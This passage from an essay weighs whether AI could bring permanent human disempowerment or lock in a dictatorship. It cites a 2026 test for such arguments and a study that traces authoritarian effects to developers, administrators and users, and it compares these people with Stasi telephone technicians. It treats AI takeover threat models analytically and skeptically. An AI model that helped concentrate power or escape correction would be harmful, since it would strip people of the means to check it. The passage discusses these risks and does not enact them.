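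*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a more cautious test. An argument for permanent disempowerment must show that AI concentrates power, and also explain how that power becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Replacing informers would not meet this test by itself, since witnesses' silence has never brought down a dictatorship. A regime could still fall through defeat in war, a split in its leadership or the loss of a foreign protector.

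A ruler would also depend on new people. Sania and colleagues found that the authoritarian effects of the six AI systems they compared resulted from choices by developers, administrators and users. These people are far fewer than a network of informers, and some of them could disable the system or quietly sell access to it. The ruler would need to know whether he could trust them. The Stasi had this problem with the technicians who connected its telephone taps, and it recruited some of them to spy on their colleagues.
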